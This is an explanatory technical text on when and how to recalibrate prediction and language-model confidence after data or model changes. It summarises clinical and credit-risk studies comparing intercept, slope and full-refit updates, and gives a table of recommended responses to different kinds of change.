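*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a set of medical reporting guidelines, repeats the rule that performance should be measured on the new data before anything is updated. This rule applies equally to language models. If an update is necessary, the simplest one is a new intercept. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models* describes fitting it by logistic regression with one free number, which is added to the old log odds. The next simplest update also refits the slope.

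Medical researchers choose between these options with a closed testing procedure, a fixed sequence of likelihood ratio tests. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* credits the version for yes-or-no outcomes to Vergouwe and colleagues, and Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, extend it to several outcomes. Every test compares a simpler option with the most flexible one:

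1. Compare the old model with a full refit. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the old model.
2. Otherwise, compare a new intercept with the full refit. If the refit is not significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare a new slope and intercept with the full refit. Use them if the refit is not significantly better, and use the full refit if it is.

In medicine, a full refit re-estimates the weight of every risk factor. For an AI model with fixed weights, the most flexible option could be to fit a separate slope and intercept for each group.

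The first test protects against needless updates, but it can miss a simple change. Suppose there are four groups, and the total log loss is 240.0 with the old correction, 236.5 with a new intercept and 234.0 with a separate slope and intercept for each group. Twice the full refit's improvement is 12.0, below the 15.5 required for its eight parameters, so the procedure keeps the old correction. Yet a direct test of the new intercept gives 7.0, well above its limit of 3.84. An engineer who expects a base-rate change in advance should therefore test the intercept directly.

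Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared these options over time. They fitted a model of death within a year of a lung transplant on patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it 24 times on later patients, once for each quarter. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths. After each update they tested the model on the next quarter's patients:

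| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated per update | Updates | Brier score | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 24 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| New slope and intercept | 2 | 24 | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 7.2 on average | 12 | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Full refit | 15 | 24 | 0.118 | 0.02 |

The one-number update did as well as any other on the Brier score. Full refits on so few deaths made the predictions far too extreme, which cancelled the benefit of fresh data. Closed testing was little better because five of its 12 updates were full refits. When each update used eight quarters of patients instead of one, the full refit's Brier score matched that of the simple updates, and its calibration slope rose to 0.76.

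The study probably overstates the value of frequent updates. Each update used patients' one-year survival outcomes for the next quarter, but in practice doctors would need a year to learn them. The delay affects all the updating strategies, though, so it doesn't explain why the simple ones did better.

If AUROC has dropped close to 0.5 within the groups that matter, none of these recalibrations will help much. The remaining options are to use a different confidence measure, retrain, or not use confidence for those inputs.

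### Recalibrating or retraining every year

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update policies on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and followed it through the loans of each year from 2010 to 2018. Yearly recalibration fitted an isotonic correction on the previous year's loans, and yearly retraining used the previous three years. Other policies updated only when the borrowers' features had shifted enough, with the type of update depending on the size of the shift and the model's recent errors. Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUROC plus that in ECE:

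| Policy over nine years | AUROC | Mean ECE | Volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Triggered: one retraining, one recalibration | 0.641 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| Triggered: one retraining, two recalibrations | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error by about a quarter but made the error vary more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the isotonic corrections overreacted to short-term noise, but sampling noise is probably a minor cause because an average year has about 150,000 loans. More likely, one year's correction often didn't fit the next year's loans, as Liu found with advertising clicks. Retraining gave a similar calibration error and also ranked borrowers better, which recalibration can't do.

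Rahman and Tabassum favour the last policy in the table for its low volatility. But its second recalibration raised the mean ECE from 0.026 to 0.032, and low volatility is no benefit if the error is larger. They also chose its thresholds using the same nine years of data they used to evaluate it, and the uncertainty intervals for volatility overlap widely. As in the transplant study, the updates assume that outcomes are known early, but many loans that will default have not yet done so a year later. The results support updating only when there is evidence of a problem, but they don't establish which trigger to use.

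### When to refit and when to check

The experiments with prompts and models suggest refitting immediately after changes whose effect is large or hard to predict. Nobody should rely on the old correction until the new labels arrive. For changes that usually have a small effect, it is enough to check the old correction on labelled data.

| Change | Response | Likely update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version, further training or lower precision | Refit at once | Slope and intercept, after checking the ranking |
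| Reasoning turned on or off, or a new confidence measure | Refit at once | New parameters, perhaps a different measure |
| New prompt style or number of options | Refit at once | Slope and intercept |
| Known change in the base rate | Refit at once | Intercept |
| New mix of known groups | Reweight the old labels, then check | None if each group has its own correction |
| New topic, language or source | Check before relying on it | Separate parameters if the gap exceeds chance |
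| Small rewording of the prompt | Check | Usually none |
| Alarm from a monitor | Check on answers given since the change | Depends on the slope, intercept and gaps |
| Time passing, with no other known change | Check on a schedule | Usually none or an intercept |

A new source can damage calibration even when the task is the same. Khan and Misri converted support messages and other texts to capital letters, which cut Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text lowered the ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116. The old correction was still worth using, but refitting reduced the ECE by a further 0.053.

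### The cost of refitting too often

The rule for fitting groups separately also applies over time. On average, refitting β improves on the old value only if the old value is off by more than the new estimate's standard error. With 200 answers at 0.90, that means an error of more than 0.11 in β, or about 2 points of confidence.

Suppose a team refits every week on 50 answers with a confidence of 0.90. The fitted confidence equals that week's accuracy, so it will swing between about 82% and 98% even if the model never changes. A rule that accepts answers at 85% or above would accept them all in one week and reject them all in another. Using several months of answers or shrinking the new value towards the old one reduces the swings. Any threshold must also be rechecked after a refit. With a cut-off of 0.9, Laya's error rate was 16.0% on the original confidences and 5.8% on the corrected ones.

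Updating a little after every outcome involves the same trade-off. Franck and colleagues cite earlier work that kept clinical regression models current this way. For a temperature on two-option questions, each labelled answer moves β by a small step:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\,z_t\,(p_t - a_t)$$

Here z is the raw logit, p is the corrected confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With answers at 0.90 confidence and a step size η of 0.02, β moves about two-thirds of the way to a new value in 115 answers. Even when nothing changes, β fluctuates around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about as much error as a single fit on 230 answers. Halving the step size reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 but doubles the time β takes to adapt.
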